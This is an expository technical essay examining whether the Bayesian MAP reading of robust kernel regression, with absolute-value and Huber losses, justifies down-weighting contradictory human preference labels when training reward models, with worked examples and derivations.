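# Does the Bayesian Reading of Robust Kernel Regression Justify Discounting Outlier Human Preference Labels in Reward Models?

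## Reward models, contradictory labels and the argument under test

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores each output of an AI system. Developers of language models use these scores to steer training towards answers that people prefer. Most of the judgements are preference labels, which record which of two outputs for the same prompt a person chose. People make mistakes and disagree with each other, so some labels contradict the scores that the rest of the data support. Several training methods give those labels less influence.

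A statistical theorem about fitting curves to noisy measurements seems to justify discounting outlier preference labels. Under its assumptions, a method that limits the influence of outlying measurements finds the most probable curve. Applying the theorem to human choices between AI outputs requires several further claims, because those choices are a different sort of data.

### How choices become scores

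Developers ask for comparisons largely because, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes, relative judgements are often easier to obtain than calibrated scores. These judgements now come from AI evaluators as well as people. Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how people choose.

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard form. Each output i has a hidden strength pᵢ, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

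P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score does not change it.

The margin of a label, m, is the modelled score of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. It is negative when the label contradicts the model. Training minimises the average of the logistic loss,

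loss(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)),

which amounts to finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the Bradley-Terry model carries no claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

In practice r is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which presents a recipe for training reasoning models, fits a 72-billion-parameter model to 82,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective and calls the resulting score a proxy for the quality of a response.

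Lambert describes two main uses for such scores. Developers can generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The second use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now one part of a longer training process. Errors in the score can seriously disrupt this training. The Nemotron-Cascade team found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's own data often made training unstable, sometimes to the point of collapse, because the reward signal was wrong or misleading.

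### A label that contradicts the fit

Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a rental contract. Output A is three plain sentences, including a warning that the notice period is ambiguous. Output B is longer and states firmly that the notice period is one month. After training on many other comparisons, the reward model scores A at 2 and B at −1, so the modelled probability that a person picks A is about 95%, but the annotator picks B.

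This label has a margin of −3 and a loss of about 3.05, whereas a label for A would have had a margin of 3 and a loss of about 0.05. In training, the slope of the loss at the margin determines how hard a label pulls on the fit. For the logistic loss, the size of that slope, the label weight, is σ(−m), which is 0.95 for the contradicting label and 0.05 for the agreeing one. The label for B therefore pulls about twenty times as hard as a label for A would.

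Whether that is a good thing depends on why the annotator picked B, which the label doesn't record. The annotator may have misclicked, or may have picked B because it sounded confident. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Or the annotator may have read both outputs carefully and thought a definite answer would serve a tenant better. The same textbook treats preference data as judgements, not ground truth, and accepts that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

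Contradictory labels are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the annotators who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement for its training corpus. The researchers on that project agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed.

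If a share q of annotators would pick the less popular output of a pair, two independent annotators disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). An average disagreement of 27.4% therefore implies an average q between 16% (if every pair is equally divisive) and 27% (if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split). A reward model that gives each output a single score can at best match the majority on every pair, so even an ideal one would contradict at least about 16% of labels.

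A label can also contradict the reward model without anyone having made a mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 300,000 labels were drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from their noiseless counterparts. All of these reversals came from the model's own randomness. Most such reversals will fall on pairs with close scores, where the choice is nearly a coin toss. A reversal with a margin of −3 is rarer, and robust methods are designed to detect rare events.

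Discounting a label means giving it less weight than the logistic loss would. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) do this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* by treating corrupted labels as sparse outliers, which they attribute to personal bias, ambiguous context, lack of training or malice. Other methods assume that a recorded label reverses the intended one with some probability. More recently, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) places reward modelling within the wider field of learning from noisy labels.

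### Kernels, priors and the most probable function

The theorem comes from another problem, estimating an unknown function f from noisy readings y₁, …, y_N taken at inputs x₁, …, x_N. Infinitely many functions pass close to the readings, so the method uses a kernel to determine which ones to prefer.

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that gives the strength of the tie between the values of f at two inputs. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, offer the squared-exponential kernel as a standard example:

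k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / ℓ²).

It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth ℓ determines what counts as far.

Each kernel comes with a measure of roughness, the RKHS norm. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that the kernel generates.) For a weighted sum of kernels, f = Σ cᵢ k(·, xᵢ), the squared norm is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

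If two inputs have a kernel value of 0.9 between them, the smoothest function that equals 1 at both has a squared norm of about 1.05, while the smoothest one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a squared norm of 20. With a kernel value of 0.1, the second function's squared norm is only about 2.2, because the two inputs are only weakly correlated under the kernel.

Regularised kernel regression picks the function that minimises

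Σ V(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) + γ‖f‖².

The loss V penalizes errors in fitting the readings, and γ sets how heavily roughness is penalized. With a squared loss, an error ten times as large gets a hundred times the penalty, so one outlying reading can bend the whole curve. Two robust alternatives are the absolute-value loss, which grows only in proportion to the error, and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

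Nothing so far involves probability. A Bayesian starts elsewhere, with a prior: a distribution that expresses beliefs about f before any data arrive. Under a Gaussian process prior, the values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian,

(f(x₁), …, f(x_n)) ~ N(0, K), where Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

so the kernel now serves as a covariance. The Bayesian also needs a noise model, or likelihood, which is the probability of the readings given the true function. Aravkin, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *The connection between Bayesian estimation of a Gaussian random field and RKHS*, write it in terms of the loss:

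p(y | f) ∝ Π exp(−V(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / 2s²),

where s sets the scale of the noise. A squared loss then corresponds to Gaussian noise, and an absolute-value loss to Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. The difference is large far from the centre. An error beyond five standard deviations turns up about once in 1.7 million readings under Gaussian noise and about once in 1,200 under Laplace noise. Someone who expects Laplace noise has less reason to bend the curve towards a wild reading.

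Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients into a posterior distribution, p(f | y) ∝ p(y | f) p(f). Frogner, in *Bayesian Interpretations of Regularization*, sets out two ways of reducing it to a single function:

MAP estimate = the f that maximises p(f | y)

posterior mean = E[f | y]

The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the function at the posterior's peak, and the posterior mean is the posterior's average. The two are the same with Gaussian noise but generally differ with Laplace noise. In an example from Aravkin and colleagues with a single reading of 1, the MAP estimate is one half and the posterior mean is lower.

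Álvarez, Rosasco and Lawrence (2012) caution in *Kernels for Vector-Valued Functions* that a loss and a noise model play the same mathematical role but differ philosophically. A likelihood describes how observations deviate from the truth, while a loss specifies how heavily to penalize errors. An engineer can therefore choose the absolute-value loss because it works, without holding any view about the noise.

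### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the case for discounting outlying preference labels runs as follows.

1. A kernel estimator with a robust loss is the MAP estimate under a Gaussian process prior and heavy-tailed noise.
2. The same holds when the data are comparisons between outputs instead of measurements.
3. Human preference labels have that kind of noise, and reward functions fit that prior.
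4. So a reward model that discounts outlying labels does what a rational learner would do.

Step 1 is a conditional statement, so it needs a proof, and data have no bearing on it. Aravkin and colleagues assume that f is a draw from the Gaussian process and that the errors follow the stated density, then derive the MAP estimate. The derivation would be valid even if nobody had ever observed that kind of noise.

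Step 2 also needs a proof, but first we have to choose a probability model for the annotator's choices. The annotator in the rental example reported "B", not a numerical value y from which to subtract f(x), so there is no residual to put into an absolute-value or Huber loss. A heavy tail has no defined meaning here until a model is chosen. The Bradley-Terry model is the obvious candidate, although *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

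Step 3 makes two empirical claims. Testing the one about noise requires data on why annotators contradict the fit, such as repeated labels on the same pair or the annotators' own reasons. Some papers settle the question by their choice of words. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists annotator disagreement and subjective judgement, along with cognitive biases, as causes of annotation errors. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), however, pooling comparisons from many evaluators recovers no neutral "human preference", only a single score that depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss. If that is right, it is unclear what true function an unusual label is supposed to misreport.

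The claim about the prior is partly a modelling choice, since someone must decide what makes two outputs similar. It also needs evidence about how human approval varies across outputs. The reward models in use are neural networks, mostly with no explicit kernel, so the prior may not describe what their developers fit.

Step 4 depends on a view about rationality as well as on the first three steps. Somebody who accepts steps 1 to 3 could still prefer the posterior mean to the MAP estimate. Álvarez and colleagues point out that Bayesian modelling separates inference from decision, and that the losses from error enter only at the decision stage. When a score will serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, errors in it carry their own losses. Step 4 also requires a method's discount to match the one that the noise model implies, which anyone can check by comparing label weights.

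Experiments can test the practical side of step 4 by measuring whether discounting produces better reward models. In an early negative result, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that attempts to filter the data generally hurt the reward model's accuracy, and that leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates did not help. Dropping a whole worker is much cruder than reducing the weight of a single label, so this result is only loosely relevant to the modern methods.

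## How a kernel penalty becomes a prior and a loss becomes a noise model

Step 1 of the argument equates a kernel estimate with the most probable function under a Gaussian process prior. The oldest version of that result covers only the squared loss. In 1970 George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba, working on smooth curves called splines, showed that penalised least squares and Bayesian estimation give the same function. Extending the result to robust losses took longer. With these losses, it is no longer obvious what "the most probable function" means, because there are infinitely many functions and each has probability zero.

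### Squared loss: the estimate is the posterior mean

Let the prior covariance of f(x) and f(x′) be λk(x, x′), where the scale λ sets how far the function's values typically lie from zero. Let each reading be yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + eᵢ, with independent Gaussian errors of variance s². K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between the data inputs, and k(x) is the column of kernel values between a new input x and those inputs.

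The readings and f(x) are then jointly Gaussian, so a standard formula gives the posterior mean. For zero-mean Gaussian vectors u and v,

E[u | v] = cov(u, v) cov(v, v)⁻¹ v.

Here u is f(x) and v is the vector of readings y. Their covariance is λk(x)ᵀ, and the covariance of the readings with each other is λK + s²I, where I is the identity matrix. So

E[f(x) | y] = λk(x)ᵀ(λK + s²I)⁻¹y = k(x)ᵀ(K + (s²/λ)I)⁻¹y.

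The kernel method starts from a search over infinitely many functions. A result called the representer theorem reduces the search to N numbers, and its proof is short. In an RKHS, the value f(xᵢ) equals the inner product of f with the function k(·, xᵢ). Any f in the space splits into a weighted sum of k(·, x₁), …, k(·, x_N) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder equals zero at every data input, so dropping it changes none of the errors, and it makes the norm smaller. The best function therefore has no remainder:

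f̂(x) = Σ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

This proof works for the squared loss and for any other loss that depends on f only through its values at the data inputs.

With the squared loss, the weights c minimise ‖y − Kc‖² + γcᵀKc. Setting the gradient to zero gives c = (K + γI)⁻¹y, and hence

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + γI)⁻¹y.

This is the posterior mean, provided that γ = s²/λ. The penalty weight is the noise variance divided by the prior scale.

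If two inputs have a kernel value of 0.9 between them and γ = 0.1, readings of 1 and 1 produce fitted values of 0.95 and 0.95, while readings of 1 and −1 produce 0.5 and −0.5. The penalty shrinks the second pair more because a function that changes so quickly is rough. The prior gives another explanation for the same result: two values with a correlation of 0.9 rarely differ by 2, so noise probably caused much of the gap.

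The estimate depends only on the ratio of noise to prior scale, so doubling both leaves every fitted value unchanged. Tuning γ by trial and error therefore amounts to choosing this ratio. Kanagawa and colleagues average the loss over the N readings instead of summing it, so their matching penalty is the noise variance divided by N, but the condition is the same.

When prior and noise are both Gaussian, the posterior is Gaussian too, so its peak is at its mean. *Bayesian Operator Learning* (Reinhardt and Zech, 2026) applies the correspondence to a harder problem, learning unknown maps between spaces of functions, such as the map from the coefficients of a differential equation to its solution. A badly chosen prior can weaken the paper's error bound. Suppose the true map's coefficients in some fixed basis shrink like j⁻². If the prior's coefficients shrink at the same rate, the bound on the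 squared error falls like N^(−3/4), ignoring logarithms. If they shrink like j⁻⁴, the prior is too smooth and the bound falls only like N^(−3/8).

### Why a function has no probability density

For losses other than the squared one, there is a tempting shortcut. Treat the prior as a density, p(f) ∝ exp(−‖f‖² / 2λ), multiply it by the likelihood and take the negative logarithm. The result is

Σ V(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / 2s² + ‖f‖² / 2λ,

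which is the kernel objective divided by 2s². The kernel estimate then maximises the posterior density, whatever the loss. Aravkin and colleagues note that many papers reason this way and that the reasoning is informal, because the density in the first step does not exist when the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions.

A density is probability per unit of volume, but infinite-dimensional spaces have no usable volume. A ball of radius 1 in such a space contains infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4, each centred half a unit along its own axis. If the small balls all have the same positive volume, the large one has infinite volume. If they have zero volume, so does the whole space, since countably many of them cover it. *MAP Estimators and Their Consistency in Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Problems* (Dashti, Law and colleagues, 2013) starts from this obstacle.

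The formula exp(−‖f‖² / 2λ) has a second defect. With probability one, a draw from the prior lies outside the RKHS, so its norm is infinite and the formula returns zero. When λ = 1, a draw can be written as Z₁b₁ + Z₂b₂ + …, where the functions bᵢ are orthonormal in the RKHS and the Zᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. The squared norm of the sum of the first m terms is Z₁² + … + Z_m², which has mean m and grows without limit as m increases.

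Kanagawa and colleagues warn that this calculation is only a heuristic, because the series converges in a weaker sense than the RKHS norm requires. Their proof uses a zero-one law, under which a draw from a Gaussian process with continuous paths lies in a given RKHS with probability either one or zero. For the RKHS of the process's own kernel, the probability is zero whenever that space is infinite-dimensional.

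Brownian motion, whose kernel is min(x, x′), clearly shows the difference between draws from the prior and functions in the RKHS. The RKHS consists of functions whose squared slope has a finite average, whereas a Brownian path is so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. The difference is much harder to notice for the squared-exponential kernel, because its draws are infinitely differentiable and belong to spaces only slightly larger than the RKHS.

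Kanagawa and colleagues argue that the kernel method can look for f in the RKHS without contradicting a prior that places f outside it, because functions in the RKHS can approximate draws from the prior well. They review results showing that when the true function has the same finite smoothness as the prior's draws, kernel regression with squared loss still approaches it at the best possible rate, if the penalty matches the noise variance as above. We should also expect a posterior mean to be smoother than the draws, because averaging many jagged curves removes most of the jaggedness.

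The shortcut is a valid proof in finite dimensions. If f is a weighted sum of finitely many fixed features, with independent Gaussian weights, the proof works because the weights have an ordinary density.

### The most probable values at a finite set of points

Aravkin and colleagues work around the missing density by considering only the values of f at finitely many points, where ordinary densities exist. They make two assumptions.

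The prior is a Gaussian process with mean zero and a known covariance λk. The readings are numbers, unlike choices between two outputs. Their errors are independent of f, and each error follows the density defined by the loss for that reading, which may differ between readings.

Under these assumptions, their Proposition 5 says the following. Take the N data inputs and any M further points, and collect the values of f at all of them in one vector. The MAP estimate of that vector is

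(f̂(x₁), …, f̂(x_{N+M})),

where f̂ is the kernel estimate with γ = s²/λ. The result covers the absolute-value and Huber losses. It also covers the Vapnik loss, which ignores errors below a threshold and grows in proportion to the excess above it.

The proof separates the values at the data inputs, g, from the values at the other points, h. The readings depend on f only through g, so

p(y, g, h) = p(y | g) p(g) p(h | g).

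Hold g fixed and choose the best h. For jointly Gaussian vectors, the covariance of h given g does not depend on what g is. The peak of p(h | g) therefore has the same height for every g, and the extra points have no effect on the choice of g. The best g maximises p(y | g) p(g), or equivalently minimises

Σ V(yᵢ − gᵢ) / 2s² + gᵀK⁻¹g / 2λ.

Now substitute g = Kc. The last term becomes cᵀKc / 2λ, and multiplying everything by 2s² gives

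Σ V(yᵢ − (Kc)ᵢ) + γcᵀKc,

which is the kernel problem after the representer theorem. So the best g is the kernel estimate at the data inputs.

The best h is its conditional mean given g, because a Gaussian density peaks at its mean. If K_h is the matrix of kernel values between the extra points and the data inputs, that mean is K_hK⁻¹g = K_hK⁻¹Kc = K_hc. These are the values of f̂ at the extra points, which completes the proof.

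The extra points were arbitrary, so the same function f̂ gives the MAP estimate however finely one samples the input space. All three robust losses are convex, so there is only one maximum.

The formula γ = s²/λ still holds when the loss changes, but s² is the noise variance only under the squared loss. With the absolute-value loss, the assumed density is proportional to exp(−|e| / 2s²), which has a standard deviation of 2√2 s². At s = 1 that is about 2.8, compared with 1 under the squared loss.

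### A mode for the whole function

Proposition 5 does not cover the function as a whole. Other work does, by comparing the probabilities of small balls instead of densities. Each function has posterior probability zero, but the ball of functions within distance δ of it usually has positive probability, so one can compare the probabilities of two such balls as δ shrinks.

Let B(f, δ) be the ball of radius δ around f. Dashti and colleagues look for a functional I such that

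P(B(f₁, δ)) / P(B(f₂, δ)) → exp(I(f₂) − I(f₁)) as δ → 0.

This is the Onsager-Machlup functional, which was first used to find the most probable paths of diffusing particles. It serves as a negative log-density where no density exists. For a Gaussian process prior it is ‖f‖² / 2λ, defined only for functions in the RKHS. Suppose λ = 1 and the kernel value between two inputs is 0.9. The smoothest function that equals 1 at both inputs has a squared norm of about 1.05, while the smoothest one that equals 1 at one input and −1 at the other has a squared norm of about 20. A tiny ball around the first function is therefore about 13,000 times as probable under the prior as an equally tiny ball around the second.

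Data enter in a simple way. If the likelihood is continuous, it hardly varies within a tiny ball, so it multiplies the ball's prior probability by a nearly constant factor. The functional for the posterior is therefore

I(f) = Σ V(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / 2s² + ‖f‖² / 2λ.

This is the expression that the shortcut produced, now with a definite meaning, and the kernel estimate minimises it.

Comparing functions two at a time does not establish that one is a strong mode, meaning a function whose ball has, in the limit, as much probability as any ball of the same radius anywhere in the space. The best centre may move as the radius shrinks, and it may lie outside the RKHS, where I is not finite. Dashti and colleagues announced a theorem that rules out these complications, but their proof was incomplete. Klebanov and Wacker (2022), in *Maximum a posteriori estimators in ℓ^p are well-defined for diagonal Gaussian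 priors*, show that Dashti and colleagues had, among other things, assumed that a best centre exists at each radius and checked the limit along only one sequence of radii. Klebanov and Wacker repaired the result for Hilbert spaces, which have inner products, and for certain spaces of sequences.

Kernel regression fits more naturally into another space, the continuous functions on a bounded region, where the distance between two functions is the largest gap between them. This is a Banach space, which has lengths but need not have inner products. *Strong maximum a posteriori estimation in Banach spaces with Gaussian priors* (Lambley, 2023) proves that in any separable Banach space, including this one, the strong modes of the posterior are the minimisers of the Onsager-Machlup functional, and at least one exists. The theorem requires that the prior give positive probability to every ball, and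 that the negative log-likelihood be continuous and not fall too fast for functions far from zero.

The absolute-value, Huber and Vapnik losses are continuous and never negative, so with finitely many readings they meet Lambley's conditions on the likelihood, and Laplace noise poses no special difficulty. The problem is harder when the data are infinite-dimensional, such as a whole noisy curve, because the negative log-likelihood can then fall without limit, a case earlier theorems did not cover. Kretschmann (2023), in *Are Minimizers of the Onsager-Machlup Functional Strong Posterior Modes?*, proves the result for this case in Hilbert spaces, for both Gaussian and Laplace noise. Part of the motivation is images with faulty pixels, where a few readings are wildly wrong.

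Step 1 therefore holds in a strong form, because the robust kernel estimate is a mode of the posterior on functions as well as at finite sets of points. However, the estimate lies in the RKHS, which has probability zero under the posterior, as it does under the prior, so the estimate is smoother than almost every function drawn from the posterior.

### The mode and the mean come apart

The one-reading example from Aravkin and colleagues shows where the difference between the mode and the posterior mean comes from. The reading is y = 1, the loss is the absolute value, and s, λ and k(x₁, x₁) all equal 1. The unknown is one number, f, with posterior density proportional to

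exp(−f²/2 − |1 − f|/2).

The MAP estimate minimises f² + |1 − f|. For f < 1, the slope is 2f − 1, so the minimum is at f = 0.5.

The mean is lower. To the left of 1, the posterior has the shape of a bell curve centred at 0.5. To the right of 1 it falls away faster than that bell curve would, so it has less weight on the right of 0.5 than on the left. Integration by parts gives a convenient formula for this example:

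E[f | y] = ½ [P(f < y | y) − P(f > y | y)].

The two probabilities are about 79% and 21%, which puts the posterior mean at 0.29.

Aravkin and colleagues print the density in their example without the factors of one half that their noise assumption and prior imply. The printed density has a mean of 0.36 and its mode is still 0.5, so their conclusion that the mean lies below the mode holds either way. The printed density is correct for s² = λ = ½, which gives the same ratio γ = 1. The discrepancy illustrates that the MAP estimate depends only on γ, the ratio of s² to λ, whereas under Laplace noise the posterior mean depends on both values.

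The size of the difference depends on the reading. With s = λ = 1, the same formulas give these values:

| Reading y | MAP estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Neither estimate exceeds 0.5, however large the reading, because the slope of the absolute-value loss is capped. The two estimates nearly agree for large readings but differ for modest ones. At y = 0.4, the MAP estimate equals the reading, even though the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 and the prior a standard deviation of only 1. This happens because the Laplace density has a sharp corner at zero error, and the posterior mode falls at that corner. The posterior mean shrinks this noisy reading heavily toward the prior mean.

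The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate. The mode is the natural choice for someone who cares only about being almost exactly right and doesn't mind how large the error is otherwise, but few users of an estimated score are in that position.

The mode of several values taken jointly need not match the modes of the individual values, which is why Proposition 5 requires the set of points to include the data inputs. Suppose the example had a second input, with no reading, whose kernel value with the first is 0.5. The most probable pair of values is 0.5 and 0.25, as the proposition implies, but the most probable value at the second input alone, after averaging over the possible values of f at the first, is about 0.16. The posterior mean does not have this problem, because the mean of a value is the same whether it is taken alone or jointly with others.

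Proposition 7 in the same paper gives the posterior mean a familiar form. It is also a weighted sum of kernels at the data inputs,

E[f(x) | y] = Σ dᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with d = K⁻¹E[g | y],

where g is again the vector of values at the data inputs. The reason is that E[f(x) | g] = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹g for a Gaussian process, and averaging this over the posterior for g gives the formula. Both estimates therefore belong to the same N-dimensional family of functions. The difference lies in the work needed to find the weights. The mode requires an optimisation, while the mean requires an average over an N-dimensional posterior, which usually calls for random sampling.

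### A simulation with outliers

Aravkin and colleagues also tested these estimators on artificial data. The true function was exp(sin(8x)) on the interval from 0 to 1, where it ranges from about 0.37 to 2.72. Each data set had 64 evenly spaced readings with Gaussian noise of variance 0.09, and they repeated each experiment 300 times. In a second experiment, each reading also had a 10% chance of being shifted by plus or minus 3, more than the function's whole range.

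They compared three methods, all using the same spline kernel and reporting a MAP estimate. One combined the squared loss with a standard likelihood-based choice of the prior scale λ. The other two used the absolute-value loss and differed only in how they set λ. One used a measure of the fit's effective number of parameters, and the other treated λ as unknown and estimated it by Bayesian sampling. The sampler relies on the equivalence between Laplace noise and Gaussian noise in which each reading has its own random variance. It drew a million samples for every reconstruction.

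Without outliers, all three methods did well, and the squared loss did best, as expected when the noise is Gaussian. With outliers, the average relative error was 0.52 for the squared loss, 0.24 for the absolute-value loss with the effective-parameters rule, and about 0.1 for the absolute-value loss with Bayesian sampling, which is close to that method's error on clean data.

Part of this advantage comes from the assumed noise variance and the choice of λ, not the shape of the loss. All three methods assumed a noise variance of 0.09, but the outliers had raised the true variance to 0.99. When Aravkin and colleagues supplied the correct variance in a third experiment, the error of the squared loss fell from 0.52 to 0.21 and that of the effective-parameters method from 0.24 to 0.15, while the Bayesian method stayed at about 0.1. The correction closed about three quarters of the gap between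 the squared loss and the best method, without discounting any individual readings. The choice of λ also mattered, since the two absolute-value methods had the same loss and noise model, yet one made more than twice the error of the other in the second experiment.

The noise in these experiments was Gaussian with occasional offsets of a fixed size, not Laplace, so the assumption under which the absolute-value estimate is the mode was false in all of them. The estimate's success is evidence that the loss is useful against gross errors, but not that it gives the correct Bayesian answer. The experimenters also added every outlier themselves, with a random sign and independently of the function, so they knew the outlying readings were wrong.

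They also computed the posterior mean, which performed virtually the same as the MAP estimate from the Bayesian method. With 64 readings of a smooth function, neighbouring readings support each value, and choosing the mode or the mean made little practical difference. The one-reading example is the opposite extreme, with only the prior to weigh against a single report.

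## How absolute-value and Huber losses discount an outlying measurement

The kernel estimate is a weighted sum of kernels, one centred on each data input, and the slope of the loss sets the weights. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ) be the residual, the gap between a reading and the fitted curve. Setting the derivative of the kernel objective to zero gives

cᵢ = V′(rᵢ) / 2γ,

where V′ is the slope of the loss. Under the squared loss this coefficient grows in proportion to the residual, without limit. Under the absolute-value loss it cannot exceed 1/2γ. With γ = 1 that is one half, which is why the MAP estimate from a single reading stayed at 0.5 however large the reading became.

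### Three losses and the noise they imply

Halving the squared loss makes comparison easier, because its slope then equals the residual. The Huber loss also needs a threshold k, where it changes from quadratic to linear. For a residual of size r, in units of the noise scale, the losses are:

| Loss | Value | Slope | Noise density, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | r²/2 | r | exp(−r²/2), Gaussian |
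| Absolute-value | r | 1 | exp(−r), Laplace |
| Huber, r ≤ k | r²/2 | r | exp(−r²/2) |
| Huber, r > k | kr − k²/2 | k | exp(−kr + k²/2) |

A negative residual has the same loss as a positive residual of equal size, but the opposite slope. The Huber density is Gaussian in the centre and exponential in the tails. Both robust losses are capped losses, meaning their slope stops growing beyond some point.

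The slope is also the rate at which the log-density falls as the error grows. Under Gaussian noise, an error of 9 is more than 13,000 times as probable as an error of 10, so someone who expects Gaussian noise will bend the curve a long way to reduce the error from 10 to 9. Under Laplace noise, the ratio is only 2.7, the same as between errors of 1 and 2.

Suppose someone measures a quantity five times and gets 1, 1, 1, 1 and −9. With no prior, the estimate is the value m with the smallest total loss. The squared loss gives the mean, −1, which is far from every reading. The absolute-value loss gives the median, 1. Under the Huber loss with threshold 1, each reading at 1 pulls the estimate upwards with force 1 − m, and the outlier pulls it downwards with a force capped at 1. The forces balance when 4(1 − m) = 1, so m = 0.75.

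If the last reading were −99, the mean would fall to −19, but the median and the Huber estimate would not change. The outlier's pull under the absolute-value and Huber losses is therefore bounded, but it never disappears. Without the outlier, the Huber estimate would be 1, so the outlier lowers it by 0.25 however far away it is. The median stays the same here only because the other four readings are equal. For the readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and −9, the median is 2, whereas without the −9 any value between 2 and 3 would be a median.

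A larger threshold moves the Huber estimate towards the mean. It is −0.25 at k = 5 and reaches −1 at k = 8.

The Huber estimate is a weighted average in which a reading has weight 1 if the size of its residual r is within the threshold k, and weight k/|r| if it is beyond it. At the solution, the outlier's residual is −9.75, so its weight is about 0.10. Moving the outlier further away increases its residual and reduces its weight by the same factor, so its pull on the estimate stays constant.

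These weights have a Bayesian meaning in the Laplace case. Pontil, Mukherjee and Girosi (1998), in *On the Noise Model of Support Vector Machine Regression*, describe Laplace noise as Gaussian noise whose variance differs randomly between measurements. Given an error of size r, the measurement's expected precision (one over its variance) is 1/r, which is the weight, so a large error is evidence of an imprecise measurement. They find the changing variance realistic because people collect data at different times and under different conditions. They obtain the Huber loss by also letting the Gaussian's mean vary within the threshold.

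### A separate shift for each reading

The Huber loss also follows from the squared loss if any reading may be off by an arbitrary amount. Write yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + oᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is ordinary Gaussian noise and oᵢ is a shift that should be zero for most readings. Choose the function and the shifts together, with a charge for the absolute size of each shift:

Σ [½(yᵢ − f(xᵢ) − oᵢ)² + k|oᵢ|].

For a given function, each shift o separately minimises ½(r − o)² + k|o|. If |r| ≤ k, the best shift is zero and the minimum is r²/2. If r > k, the best shift is r − k and the minimum is k²/2 + k(r − k) = kr − k²/2. These minimum values are the Huber loss. Mateos and Giannakis (2011), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression via Sparsity Control*, prove the equivalence for kernel regression, where the objective also includes the roughness penalty.

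Their algorithm alternates between fitting the function to the corrected readings and recomputing the shifts. On the five readings above, the successive estimates are −1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.64 and 0.73, converging to 0.75. In the first round even the four good readings receive shifts, because the outlier has pulled the initial estimate away from them. By the end only the outlier has a shift, which is −8.75. Subtracting it leaves a corrected reading of −0.25, and the mean of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −0.25 is 0.75. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2013) likewise describes linear regression with the Huber loss as least squares after subtracting the estimated outliers.

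The correction always falls short of the full residual by exactly k, and this remainder keeps pulling on the estimate. Mateos and Giannakis also consider a fixed penalty for every non-zero shift. The best shift for an outlier is then the whole residual, so the outlier has no influence and the estimate is 1. A loss whose slope falls back to zero for extreme outliers is called redescending, and it can have several local minima. In this example, any penalty below 50 creates a local minimum at −9, where the fit keeps the single outlier and discards the four readings that agree.

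A Bayesian can read the penalty k|o| as a Laplace prior on the shifts. The Huber estimate is then the joint mode, the most probable combination of function and shifts. Averaging over the possible shifts instead gives the noise density of a Gaussian error plus a Laplace one, and the most probable value for the five readings drops from 0.75 to about 0.52. The averaging allows for small shifts in the good readings too, so those readings count for less against the outlier.

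Under the prior, the shifts are unrelated to the inputs, which is often false. In simulated regressions, *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* (2024) found that the method performed well when the shifts were unrelated to the inputs but gave significantly biased slope estimates when the two were correlated.

Mateos and Giannakis applied their method to records of electricity use, where outliers come from faulty meters but also from holidays, strikes and major sporting events. A meter may be accurate on a holiday. Discounting its reading makes sense if a utility wants to estimate the load on an ordinary day, but not if it wants to know how much electricity people used. Holidays also fall on particular dates, so these shifts depend on the inputs. The same questions arise for reward models that give each label its own shift.

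### Huber's worst-case argument

Peter Huber proposed the loss in 1964 and justified it without a prior. He assumed that a share ε of the readings come from an unknown distribution symmetric about the true value, and that the rest have Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1. He proved that the Huber loss minimizes the estimator's worst-case variance in large samples under such contamination.

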